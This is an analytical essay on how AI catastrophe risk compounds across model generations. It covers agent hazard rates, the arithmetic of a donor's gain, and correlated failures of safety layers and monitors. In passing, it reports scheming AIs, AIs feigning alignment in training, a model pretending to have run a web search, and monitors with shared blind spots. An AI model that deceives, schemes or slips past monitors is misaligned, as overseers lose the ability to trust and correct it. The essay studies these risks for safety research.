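Even a reliable figure for total risk would not show whether the hazard rises or falls from one event to the next. Researchers have had the same difficulty with a much less serious failure, that of AI agents failing at tasks, even with tens of thousands of observations. METR tests these agents, which are systems that work in many steps, on tasks that take humans from seconds to many hours. The hazard here is the risk that an agent fails at a given point in a task.

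Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard of failing is constant for each minute a human would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. This would make sense if a task were a chain of steps and failing at any of them ruined the attempt. A constant hazard also implies that the tasks an agent can do with 80% reliability are about a third as long as those it can do with 50% reliability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

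Humans did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of 1.5 hours and still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would have been only 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, not four.)

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to the data, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

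Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and s sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model and suggested comparing them to large, long-lived mammals, which have probably evolved better ways of correcting errors in their cells. Because of Hamilton's analysis, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Typical values of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, the hazard falls by about 24% each time task length doubles (own calculation).

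Ord also warned that the data provide little information about very reliable performance. The Weibull curve fits about as well as the log-logistic curve that METR uses, but the longest task that an agent can complete 99% of the time is twenty times longer on the log-logistic curve. This is a serious problem for extrapolating to catastrophes, because the failures of interest are usually much rarer than 1 in 100.

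Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that curves like Hamilton's cannot establish that the hazard falls within a task, however much data goes into them, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose half of the tasks have a constant hazard of 0.5% a minute and the other half 5%. The average hazard starts at 2.75%. After an hour, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, and the average for the attempts still going is about 0.8%, although the hazard of each task has not changed (own calculation). Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

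Running the same task repeatedly helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of the tasks of some length. If it has a 50% chance on each task, it will succeed twice in a row on a quarter of them, but if it always succeeds at the easy half and never at the hard half, it will succeed twice on half of them. In METR's data, all the runs of a given model on a given task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent, so differences between tasks clearly matter.

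Zhao uses this to test the shape of the hazard. Two runs of a task have twice the cumulative hazard of one, so if the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. More generally, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This factor is 4 if k is 0.5, when the hazard falls, and 1.4 if k is 2, when it rises.

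Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The five most capable models in the older release appeared to have a rising hazard. In the main analysis of the newer release, nine of the ten leading models also appeared to have a rising hazard, but none did when Zhao excluded tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured.

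The test is valid only if runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, and a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are harder in some other way, the hazard may appear to rise only for that reason. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

Nobody can do the equivalent for a terminal catastrophe, because there is only one history and the series ends at the first failure. Testers can repeat a sandbox test thousands of times on each new model, but this only measures how a particular kind of misbehavior changes, not how often it would lead to catastrophe. A modeler therefore has to assume a shape for the terminal hazard. The safest approach is to repeat the calculation with rising, level and falling hazards that give the same total risk, and check whether the conclusion changes.

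## Calculating what one contribution changes

How a terminal hazard changes across generations is hard to learn, but it has little effect on the calculation a donor needs most. If her contribution lowers every hazard by the same small fraction, the increase in humanity's chance of surviving the whole series depends almost entirely on the cumulative hazard. Twenty generations with a hazard of 2% each give the same increase, to two significant digits, as twenty generations whose hazards rise evenly from 1% to 3%.

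### The gain in survival

Suppose a contribution lowers each hazard from h to (1 − δ)h, where δ is the *proportional cut*. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. If the effect of a gift is proportional to its size, $100,000 produces a cut of one in a million. Assume also that the events are independent, the cut lasts through the whole series, and the danger ends with the last event.

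The chance of getting through one event rises from 1 − h to 1 − h + δh, which is the same as multiplying it by 1 + δh/(1 − h). The survival probability S is the product of these chances, so the contribution multiplies S by one such factor for every event. When δ is tiny, the terms that contain δ² or higher powers are negligible, which leaves (own calculation)

gain in S ≈ δ × S × [h₁/(1 − h₁) + h₂/(1 − h₂) + … + hₙ/(1 − hₙ)].

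If risk accumulates continuously, the derivation is shorter. The contribution lowers the cumulative hazard from H to (1 − δ)H, so survival rises from e^(−H) to e^(−H) × e^(δH). For small δ, e^(δH) is about 1 + δH, and

gain in S ≈ δ × H × e^(−H).

Demographers know this formula well. Keyfitz (1977) derived it in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?* for the effect of a small proportional cut in death rates at every age.

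The approximation also works for hazard cuts much larger than one donor could make. In Gan's model, a month of safety research at the usual share of computing power cuts every later hazard by 8.3%. An extra month before the full-speed takeoff would raise the chance of survival from 25% to 28.0%, ignoring the small risk during that month. The approximation gives 27.9% (own calculation).

In the continuous formula, H measures how much danger there is to remove, and e^(−H) is the chance that nothing goes wrong. The gain is small when the series is very safe, because the donor has little to prevent, and when it is very dangerous, because another catastrophe is likely to follow any that the donor prevents. The gain is largest, at about 0.37δ, when H is 1, which corresponds to a total risk of 63%.

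Each event's term in this gain depends only on its own hazard, so a late generation contributes as much as an equally dangerous early one. If ten generations divide Gan's scenario into equal steps of capability, the same proportional cut in hazard produces a gain about eight times as large at the tenth generation as at the first, purely because the tenth is more dangerous (own calculation).

### Why a single event gives more

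Now suppose the whole risk, R, comes from a single event. A proportional cut of δ lowers it by δR. This reduction is at least as large as the one from applying the same cut to a series of events with the same total risk.

To see why, we can imagine that the series continues after a catastrophe, so that more than one can occur. *Revivorship and life lost to mortality* (Schmertmann 2020) applies this idea to human deaths, with people returning to life and facing the same death rates again. If events arrive independently and the cumulative hazard is H, the probability of exactly one event is H × e^(−H), which is the gain formula without the δ.

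In practice, a donor with a tiny δ can help only if there is exactly one would-be catastrophe. If there are none, she has nothing to stop. If there are two, she has to stop both, which has a one-in-a-trillion chance when δ is one in a million. When the risk comes from a single event, there can't be a second would-be catastrophe, so stopping the first is always enough.

| Case | No would-be catastrophe | Exactly one | Two or more |
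|---|---|---|---|
| One event with a 33.2% hazard | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Twenty generations at 2% | 66.8% | 27.2% | 6.0% |
| Gan's full-speed scenario (H = ln 4) | 25.0% | 34.7% | 40.3% |

(Own calculation.)

The donor's gain in each case is δ times the figure in the "exactly one" column. The first two cases have the same total risk, but the gain is larger in the case with a single event. Their "exactly one" figures differ by 6.0 percentage points, which is the chance that a second catastrophe would have followed the first.

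### Delay and rescue

A contribution that stops one catastrophe may only delay catastrophe, because another can follow. Suppose that the contribution stops each would-be catastrophe with probability δ. The first one arises with probability R, so the contribution stops it with probability exactly δR. If the contribution fails to stop it, the series ends as it would have without the contribution. The chance of at least delaying a catastrophe is therefore δR, however many events there are. The chance of a rescue, in which humanity also survives everything that follows, is smaller, at about δHe^(−H).

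| Total risk | Chance of delay | Gain in final survival | Share of delays that end in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001δ | 0.001δ | 99.95% |
| 5% | 0.05δ | 0.049δ | 97% |
| 33% | 0.33δ | 0.27δ | 81% |
| 50% | 0.50δ | 0.35δ | 69% |
| 63% | 0.63δ | 0.37δ | 58% |
| 75% | 0.75δ | 0.35δ | 46% |
| 95% | 0.95δ | 0.15δ | 16% |
| 99% | 0.99δ | 0.05δ | 5% |

(Own calculation, for risk that accumulates continuously.)

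The distinction hardly matters when the total risk is 5% or less. At 75%, most delays end in a later catastrophe.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Repeated Resuscitation*, use the same idea to describe progress in medicine. In their model, a fall in the death rate saves some of the people who would have died, who then face the same death rates as everyone else. Of every 100,000 American women, 1,719 would reach the age of 90 at the death rates of 1900, and 18,933 would at those of 1980. Of the additional 17,214 women, 4,124 would have been saved once, 4,947 twice, and 1,813 five or more times. Unlike a century of medical progress, a donation that cuts risk by one in a million is unlikely to save the same person more than once.

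Vaupel and Yashin also show that if the death rates of American men in 1980 had fallen by half, more men would have died at each age after 82 than at the old rates, because their deaths had been postponed. At the old rates, a quarter of men would still have been alive at 82. For very small cuts, this crossover comes when survival at the old rates has fallen to about 37%, which is where H reaches 1. The gain from a contribution peaks at the crossover and then shrinks, because postponed catastrophes begin to arrive faster than the contribution postpones new ones.

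The length of a delay depends on how the hazard changes over time. If the hazard is constant and the series has no end, a 1% cut lengthens the expected time to catastrophe by about 1%. If the hazard rises, the delay is shorter because the next danger comes sooner. Human death rates rise steeply with age, and Keyfitz found that cutting all of them by 1% would have raised the life expectancy of American men in 1964 by only about 0.2%. AI catastrophes might behave similarly. Most of the danger in Gan's scenario comes near the end, so many of the delays there would be short.

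Whether the difference-making probability is δR or the smaller gain in final survival depends on what counts as a better outcome. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term future should use the gain in final survival. If a few more years of life for the people now alive also count, then delaying the catastrophe makes a difference, and the probability is δR. The argument for giving to AI safety that Kosonen examines is based on the number of people in the far future, so the gain in final survival is the relevant figure there.

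Both figures assume that the world after a narrow escape faces the same hazards as any other world at that stage. Keyfitz thought this assumption was too optimistic for diseases, because people saved from cancer would probably be more vulnerable to other illnesses than the average person of their age. Near-catastrophes with AI might likewise happen mostly in worlds where developers are careless, but they might also frighten developers into taking more care.

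### Twenty generations at 2%

In the illustrative series of twenty generations with a hazard of 2% each, suppose that a contribution lowers all twenty hazards by one in a million, from 2% to 1.999998%. Then (own calculation):

- the chance that it delays a catastrophe is 3.3 in 10 million
- the gain in final survival is 2.7 in 10 million
- the gain in final survival if the work helps at only one generation is 1.4 in 100 million.

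About 82% of the delays turn into rescues. In the remaining 18%, the catastrophe happens about seven generations later on average, or a little over two years if a new generation arrives every four months.

Work that helps at all twenty generations is about twenty times as valuable as work that helps at one, because the gain is a sum of twenty equal terms. This is a good reason to prefer research whose results carry over to later models, if such research exists. But it doesn't show that a donor has a better chance of making a difference with a series of events than with a single one. If the same 33% total risk came from a single event, the same proportional cut would lower it by 3.3 in 10 million, slightly more than the 2.7 in 10 million for the series.

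Repetition alone therefore does not increase how much Kosonen's donor reduces the risk. Her $10,000 gift cuts it by a proportion of 1 in 10 million, and spreading the 0.1% risk over twenty generations makes that reduction smaller by about one part in 2,000.

Whether the risk comes as a series or a single event matters more when the total risk is high. In Gan's scenario, where the cumulative hazard is ln 4, cutting the hazard throughout a continuous series by a fraction δ raises final survival by 0.35δ, while cutting the probability of a single event by the same fraction raises it by 0.75δ. If δ is one in a million, the gains are 3.5 and 7.5 in 10 million, respectively.

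Dividing a period into smaller parts leaves the total risk unchanged, but it changes how much is gained by cutting the risk of each part by a fraction δ. If the 75% risk belongs to one event, the gain is 0.75δ. If it is split equally, the gain is 0.50δ for two events, 0.39δ for six, and 0.36δ for eighteen monthly events (own calculation). Lowering a 75% probability by 1%, to 74.25%, requires a cut of about 2.1% in each month's hazard. A 1% cut in the risk for the whole period is therefore a larger contribution than a 1% cut in each month's risk. When the total risk is 0.1%, the two are almost equal, and the choice of unit has no practical effect.

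The right calculation depends on what the contribution does. Some safety work might fix a single flaw that would otherwise doom the whole takeoff, in which case the single-event figure is appropriate. The series better describes a monitoring system that catches dangerous behavior one incident at a time, because catching the first incident gives no protection against the next.

### Adding more events

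The comparisons so far have kept the total risk the same. Suppose instead that the series gets longer while every generation's hazard stays at 2% and the contribution always lowers it by an absolute 2 in 100 million.

| Generations | Total risk | Chance of delay, per 10 million | Gain in final survival, per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 33% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
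| 50 | 64% | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 87% | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 98% | 9.8 | 0.7 |

(Own calculation.)

The gain from the contribution rises at first, because each added generation gives it another chance to help. The gain peaks at about 1/h generations, here 50, and then falls. It is the same at 100 generations as at 20. With 20 generations, humanity will probably survive without the donor, and with 100, it will probably not survive even if she stops one catastrophe. The chance of a delay keeps rising toward one in a million, because a long enough series will almost certainly include a first catastrophe to stop.

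In a very long series, this fall means that a tiny-looking change in total risk can require an enormous reduction in the risk of each period. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. Bostrom's calculation assumes that humanity could last another billion years, with 10¹⁶ lives still to come, so the cut of 1 in 100 million must apply to the total risk over ten million centuries. Thorstad points out that even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of less than about 1.8 in a million per century (he gives 1.6, but the formula yields 1.8). Many of the people who care most about such risks put the danger at 15% to 20% in this century alone.

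With a hazard of 20% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about 2 in 10 billion. Lowering each century's hazard by a millionth of its value would raise that chance by about 5 in a quadrillion (own calculation).

When survival to the end is that unlikely, the expected length of the future is a more useful measure, and it gives credit for delay. Thorstad calculates it for a series with a constant total risk of r per century and a population of ten billion. An action that removes 1% of one component of that risk, b, in this century only adds 10¹² × 0.01b/r expected years of human life. If the action removes the same 1% in every century, it adds

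10¹² × 0.01b / [r × (r − 0.01b)].

A lasting cut in risk is worth about 1/r times as much as a cut in this century alone, where r is the risk per century. That is five times as much at a 20% risk and a hundred times at 1% (own calculation). At 20%, the ratio stays near five even over 10,000 centuries, because humanity is unlikely to reach many of them.

Thorstad applies this to a $250 billion program against biological threats, using published estimates of the threat. On the highest set of estimates, and with a total risk of 20% per century, the program costs $50 to $200 per year of life saved if it lowers the risk permanently, and $250 to $1,000 if it lowers the risk only in this century. His benchmark for good global health programs is about $100, so how long the reduction lasts can change which charity looks better.

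### Harms that can happen again

The calculation is very different for recoverable harms, such as a deleted database or a leaked file. Preventing one counts as a success even if another happens the next day, so the contribution matters whether or not people survive the whole series. One can measure its effect by counting incidents. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of uses multiplied by the probability of failure per use.

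Suppose that a contribution lowers the probability of a harmful incident by 1 in 100 million per use. Over a billion uses, it averts ten incidents on average. If the uses are independent, the probability that it averts at least one is 1 − e^(−10), or about 99.995% (own calculation). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), ChatGPT alone was about to reach a billion weekly users in the middle of 2026, which implies at least a billion uses a week.

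Even a tiny cut in the rate of a common fault can prevent cases over billions of conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, a minor deception, in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations. Reducing that rate by one millionth of its value would avert 0.35 cases per billion conversations on average, with a 30% chance of averting at least one. Over three billion conversations, the chance is about 65% (own calculation).

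These rates can be hard to predict. Without looking at the real figures, Williams and colleagues forecast only 1.7 cases per 100,000, about a twentieth of the actual rate. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They also warn that a test of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of seeing at least one case is about 10% (own calculation).

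Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolate from the questions with the highest probabilities. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful, but a tenfold error would matter here, because if the expected number of averted incidents were one instead of ten, the chance of averting any would fall from near certainty to 63% (own calculation).

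In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal weights to make a rare failure common, then correct mathematically for the change. For one family of events, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The two models they tested were small, because checking the estimates took so many samples.

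The near certainty of averting at least one incident also depends on incidents being independent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found that a session in which a coding agent acted against its user's wishes was followed by another such session 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after other sessions. Clustering leaves the average number of averted incidents unchanged, but it can greatly lower the chance of averting any. If incidents came only in outbreaks of 1,000 and the contribution prevented whole outbreaks, an average of ten averted incidents would mean a 1% chance of averting any (own calculation).

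By these figures, a person who works on frequent, recoverable harms can be almost sure of preventing some of them, even if her effect on each use is minute. That resolves one version of the worry about tiny probabilities, but the same figures can't be applied to human extinction. Jones and colleagues write that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day. If they handled just one billion a day for a year without a terminal catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on a constant terminal hazard would be about 8 in a trillion per query (own calculation). A cut of 1 in 100 million per query would be more than a thousand times as large as that bound.

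Preventing recoverable harms could still lower the terminal hazard indirectly, as Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis implies. The size of that reduction depends on how strongly those harms affect the terminal hazard, and the number of incidents averted doesn't measure that.

### Common errors

When a catastrophe would be unrecoverable, adding across generations overstates both the total risk and the gain from reducing it. A hazard of 2% at each of 100 generations adds up to 200%. Cutting each hazard by one millionth of its value raises the chance of survival by 0.27 in a million, but adding the reductions gives 2 in a million. A contribution that stops a fraction δ of would-be catastrophes can gain at most δR, and R is at most 1, so the gain here can't exceed one in a million. Adding works for recoverable harms only because the result is an average number of incidents, which can be greater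 than 1.

People find such problems difficult even when they are given the probabilities. In an experiment reported in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025), 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among projects to reduce three independent existential risks. The chance of surviving all three is the product of the chances of surviving each, so improving the lowest chance can matter most. For two risks with survival chances of 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The pattern persisted when the instructions emphasized survival. Adding the survival chances instead of multiplying them would not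 explain the mistakes, because someone maximizing the sum would have put all the money into the project that lowered its risk most per dollar.

Another error is to compare a series with a single event that has a different total risk. If Kosonen's donor faces twenty generations at 2% risk each instead of a single event at 0.1%, her gain rises some 270 times, from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 37 million. The whole increase comes from assuming a higher total risk. A single event with a 33% risk, about the same total as the twenty generations, would have raised her gain about 330 times (own calculation).

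People also forget the dangers that remain after a success. In Keyfitz's example, a cure for cancer in the United States of the 1970s would at first have lowered the death rate by nearly 18%. But at 1964 death rates, eliminating cancer would have added only about 2.3 years, or 3%, to men's life expectancy, because many of those saved would soon have died of heart disease or something else.

For AI, the remaining dangers include those that safety research doesn't address. Thorstad criticizes the published estimates for biological threats because they leave out all other existential risks. If other dangers add a cumulative hazard of 0.5 over the same twenty generations, they multiply the donor's gain in the probability of final survival by e^(−0.5), or 0.61, reducing it from 2.7 in 10 million to 1.7 in 10 million (own calculation).

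## Checking whether the events share a cause

The calculations so far assume that the events are independent, so that surviving one generation of models doesn't change the estimated risk from the next. This assumption may be wrong. Suppose every developer relies on the same method of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend). Every generation built with it is dangerous if the method has a flaw that every capable model can exploit, and safe if the method is sound. Because nobody knows which is true, the series is closer to a single random event than to twenty independent ones.

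In Gan's formal example, the hazard of every later model depends on one unknown number, the productivity of safety research. If that research turns out to be unproductive, protection fails for all the later models together. The last model of the takeoff starts with a hazard about 57 times a regulator's ceiling. At the assumed productivity, a company that put all its computing power into safety research could close that gap in 17.2 months. At half that productivity, it would need more than 34 months (own calculation), but the whole takeoff lasts only 30 months in the scenario.

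### One-time or compounding risk

People who worry about an AI takeover disagree about whether the danger ends once people survive the first dangerous AI. On the one-time view, the danger comes when an AI first becomes powerful enough to take control. If that AI treats people well, it will try to keep its goals stable and build successors that share them, so people will probably stay safe. Gan assumes a version of this in the model, where the hazard stops at the end of the takeoff, for example because a top AI that is still under control can help align the next ones.

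Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a strategy in which people let one set of AIs do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions, ideally as soon as the AIs are just capable enough to automate safety work. This goes well only if those AIs aren't scheming and are good enough at the job. If they are scheming, every later generation inherits the problem, so the handover is one risk event that affects all the rest.

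The opposing view is that alignment becomes uncertain again with each successor. An AI that designs a more capable AI can make mistakes, as people can, and aligning a much more capable mind may be a new and harder problem. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue for this view over a period of a few thousand years. They argue that safety measures always depend on something fallible, such as a human overseer or an off switch. AI might also help to make AI safer, but they expect danger and safety to advance unevenly, with new abilities sometimes getting ahead of the protections. They also think that researchers with a safe system would go on to build a more powerful one.

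They acknowledge that their argument requires the periods of danger to be at least partly independent, since small risks accumulate if they are "not perfectly correlated". With a 1% hazard in each of a hundred periods, the total risk is 63% if the periods are independent, but 1% if one common factor decides them all (own calculation). They describe the events as "somewhat independent" because the AI systems, places and oversight techniques would differ. This is plausible over thousands of years, but less so for the next few generations of systems from the same few companies.

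A position between the two is also possible. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* presents figures that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave in 2023. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15% from AI systems that humans build and 7% from smarter systems that those AIs build later. If the human-built systems did not take over, the remaining risk would therefore be about 8%. A contribution that cut both hazards by a fraction δ would raise final survival by 0.21δ, compared with 0.22δ if the whole risk were a single event (own calculation). With these numbers, the dispute makes hardly any difference to a donor.

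### Layers of safety

Dependence also matters within a single event, because a catastrophe usually has to get past several protections. Cappelen and colleagues describe four layers, any one of which would be enough to save humanity:

- a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful
- a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research
- alignment, in which powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity
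- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI that does.

If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 10% per layer it is 66%, and at 90% it is 1 in 10,000. (Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but it is the chance of destruction that differs by that factor.)

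Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is correct, even if the layers are related, when each figure is the probability that a layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. It is a mistake to judge each layer separately and then multiply. Suppose that each of four layers, judged by itself, fails half the time, but that in a quarter of possible worlds a common cause makes all four fail. Multiplying the separate figures gives a chance of destruction of about 6%, but the actual chance is about 26%, and it would be 50% if the layers always failed together (own calculation). One plausible common cause is conflict between humans and AI over resources and control, which Cappelen and colleagues point out would make both alignment and oversight harder.

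*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent, and 10% if they always fail together. A 1% chance of something that defeats all ten would raise the probability to 1%, which is 100 million times the independent figure (own calculation). A claim that many layers make a system extremely safe therefore depends mostly on how the layers' failures are related.

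Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as sudden jumps in capability or AIs that pretend to be aligned during training. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model) share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalize from their alignment training in dangerous ways. The exception is a proposal to build AI that answers questions but pursues no goals. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it doesn't show how likely any of these weaknesses is, but the overlap makes it hard to believe that the techniques would fail completely independently.

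### A dangerous world and a safe one

Now suppose there are two possible worlds. With probability 1/3, alignment is very hard and the hazard is 30% per generation. Otherwise, alignment is easy and the hazard is 0.1% per generation. Over twenty generations, the total risk is about 35%, close to the 33% for twenty independent hazards of 2% (own calculation). As before, a contribution cuts every hazard by a small fraction δ.

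| | Dangerous world | Safe world | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per generation | 30% | 0.1% | 10.1% at first |
| Final survival | 0.08% | 98.0% | 65.4% |
| Gain in final survival | 0.007δ | 0.020δ | 0.015δ |

The gain is 0.015δ, about an eighteenth of the 0.27δ in the independent case. For a cut of one in a million, the gain is 15 in a billion, compared with 270 in a billion if the events are independent.

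Preventing a single catastrophe is almost useless in the dangerous world, because others would almost certainly follow. If the series could continue after each catastrophe, there would be six on average, and the chance of exactly one would be only 0.7%. In the safe world, preventing one would almost certainly be enough, but there is a 98% chance that none would happen. Exactly one catastrophe is much more likely in the independent series, so preventing a single one helps more often there.

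The chance of at least delaying a catastrophe is still δR, or 0.35δ. But only about 4% of the delays end in final survival, compared with 82% in the independent series.

This result holds for other numbers too, although its size changes. For risk that accumulates continuously, the gain δHe^(−H) can be written as −δ × S × ln S, where S = e^(−H) is the probability of survival. The gain is zero at S = 0 and S = 1 and concave in between, so averaging it over worlds with different survival probabilities gives a smaller gain than a single world with the average survival probability. For a given total risk, uncertainty about a shared hazard can therefore only lower the gain from a small uniform cut.

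The loss can be modest. If the hazard is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%, the total risk is again 33%, but the gain is 0.20δ. The donor gains less in the original example because one of the possible hazards is so high that survival is nearly impossible.

### Why the average hazard falls

In this example, an observer's estimate of the hazard falls as humanity survives, even though no model becomes safer. Humanity would be very unlikely to survive ten generations in a dangerous world, so surviving them is strong evidence that the world is safe.

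| Generations survived | Probability that the world is dangerous | Average hazard at the next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 26% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 0.1% |

(Own calculation.)

Zhao described the same effect for easy and hard tasks. An observer might credit ten generations without a catastrophe to better safety research, when the actual hazard had been 0.1% all along. Safety research may also reduce the hazard, and an observer can't distinguish the two explanations using only a record of survival.

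Putting the falling average hazards into the formula for a donor's gain gives 0.29δ, about nineteen times the correct 0.015δ (own calculation). Multiplying the chances of surviving each average hazard still gives the right total risk. The formula for the gain is wrong here because it assumes that a rescue leaves the later hazards unchanged, while a would-be catastrophe is evidence that the world is dangerous. If a donor's work prevents a catastrophe at the first generation, the probability that the world is dangerous rises from 33% to 99%, and humanity's chance of surviving the remaining nineteen generations is about 0.8%.

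That last figure assumes that nobody reacts. But Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a lasting ban on dangerous research, and mention that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. Stopping one event could therefore raise the hazard of a later one. In their "Crucial Scenario", a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody intervenes because the city survives, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The researchers don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing one may barely affect the chance of a ban and certainly avoids the direct harm.

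### Contributions that solve the whole problem

A shared cause can also help the donor, if one discovery removes it. Suppose that a contribution has a probability δ of solving alignment for every generation and otherwise does nothing. It then saves every world that would have ended in catastrophe with probability δ, so the gain is

δ × R.

This is the single-event figure. With the two possible worlds, the gain is 0.35δ, more than twenty times the gain from cutting every hazard by δ. In the independent series, the gain is 0.33δ, only about a fifth more than the 0.27δ from the same uniform cut.

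On average, the two kinds of contribution remove the same fraction of the hazard at each generation, but the successes of the all-or-nothing contribution occur together. In the dangerous world, protection at one generation is wasted without protection at nearly all the others.

For the same reason, larger cuts have increasing returns.

| Cut in every hazard | Final survival, two possible worlds | Final survival, independent 2% hazards |
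|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 65.5% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 67.3% | 81.8% |
| 90% | 84.7% | 96.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

(Own calculation.)

With two possible worlds, removing the first half of the hazard adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, while removing the last tenth adds 15. A donor who thinks the world is like this should prefer a small chance of a nearly complete solution to a reliable small improvement. The way people's contributions depend on each other also matters, especially when a group decides together.

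The same money need not buy the same δ in both cases. Research that reliably catches 1% more dangerous behavior may not have a 1% chance of solving alignment forever. Dung and Mai doubt that any single technique could be dependable enough to prevent catastrophe alone, and prefer several protections with different weaknesses. By their reasoning, a technique that fails often may still deserve funding if it works where the others fail. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 1% for $1 billion is already in the all-or-nothing form, so reading it as a cut in each generation's hazard changes the estimate.

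### Testing for a shared cause

Even surviving all twenty generations would provide very little evidence about whether they share a cause. The chance of doing so is 66.8% if each generation has an independent 2% hazard, and 65.4% under the model with two possible worlds (own calculation).

Testers can learn more from failures that are not terminal. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of 1,000 staged attacks. They will both miss about 10 of the same attacks if their misses are independent, and the same 100 if they have exactly the same blind spot. Testers can make the same comparison between successive generations, or between models from different developers. Attacks of mixed difficulty will produce some overlap even without a common flaw, so testers should measure overlap among attacks that are about equally hard. Zhao similarly warns that repeated runs of AI agents can agree just because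 testers launched them together on the same infrastructure. Using runs from separate batches avoids that problem.

Studies of ordinary mistakes have found a lot of overlap:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions from older models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while for human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent (own calculation).
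- In a test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and also between more accurate models.

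These results are a good reason not to count several AI monitors as independent layers. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, because answering a question about Colombian law incorrectly is very different from trying to escape human control.

Researchers also disagree about whether tests on weaker models can reveal the flaws that matter. Some argue that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", meaning the first time that failure would be irreversible. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects replies to this argument, including that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Carlsmith similarly notes in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that developers could catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from the attempts. He adds that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by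 practicing in similar conditions where less is at stake.

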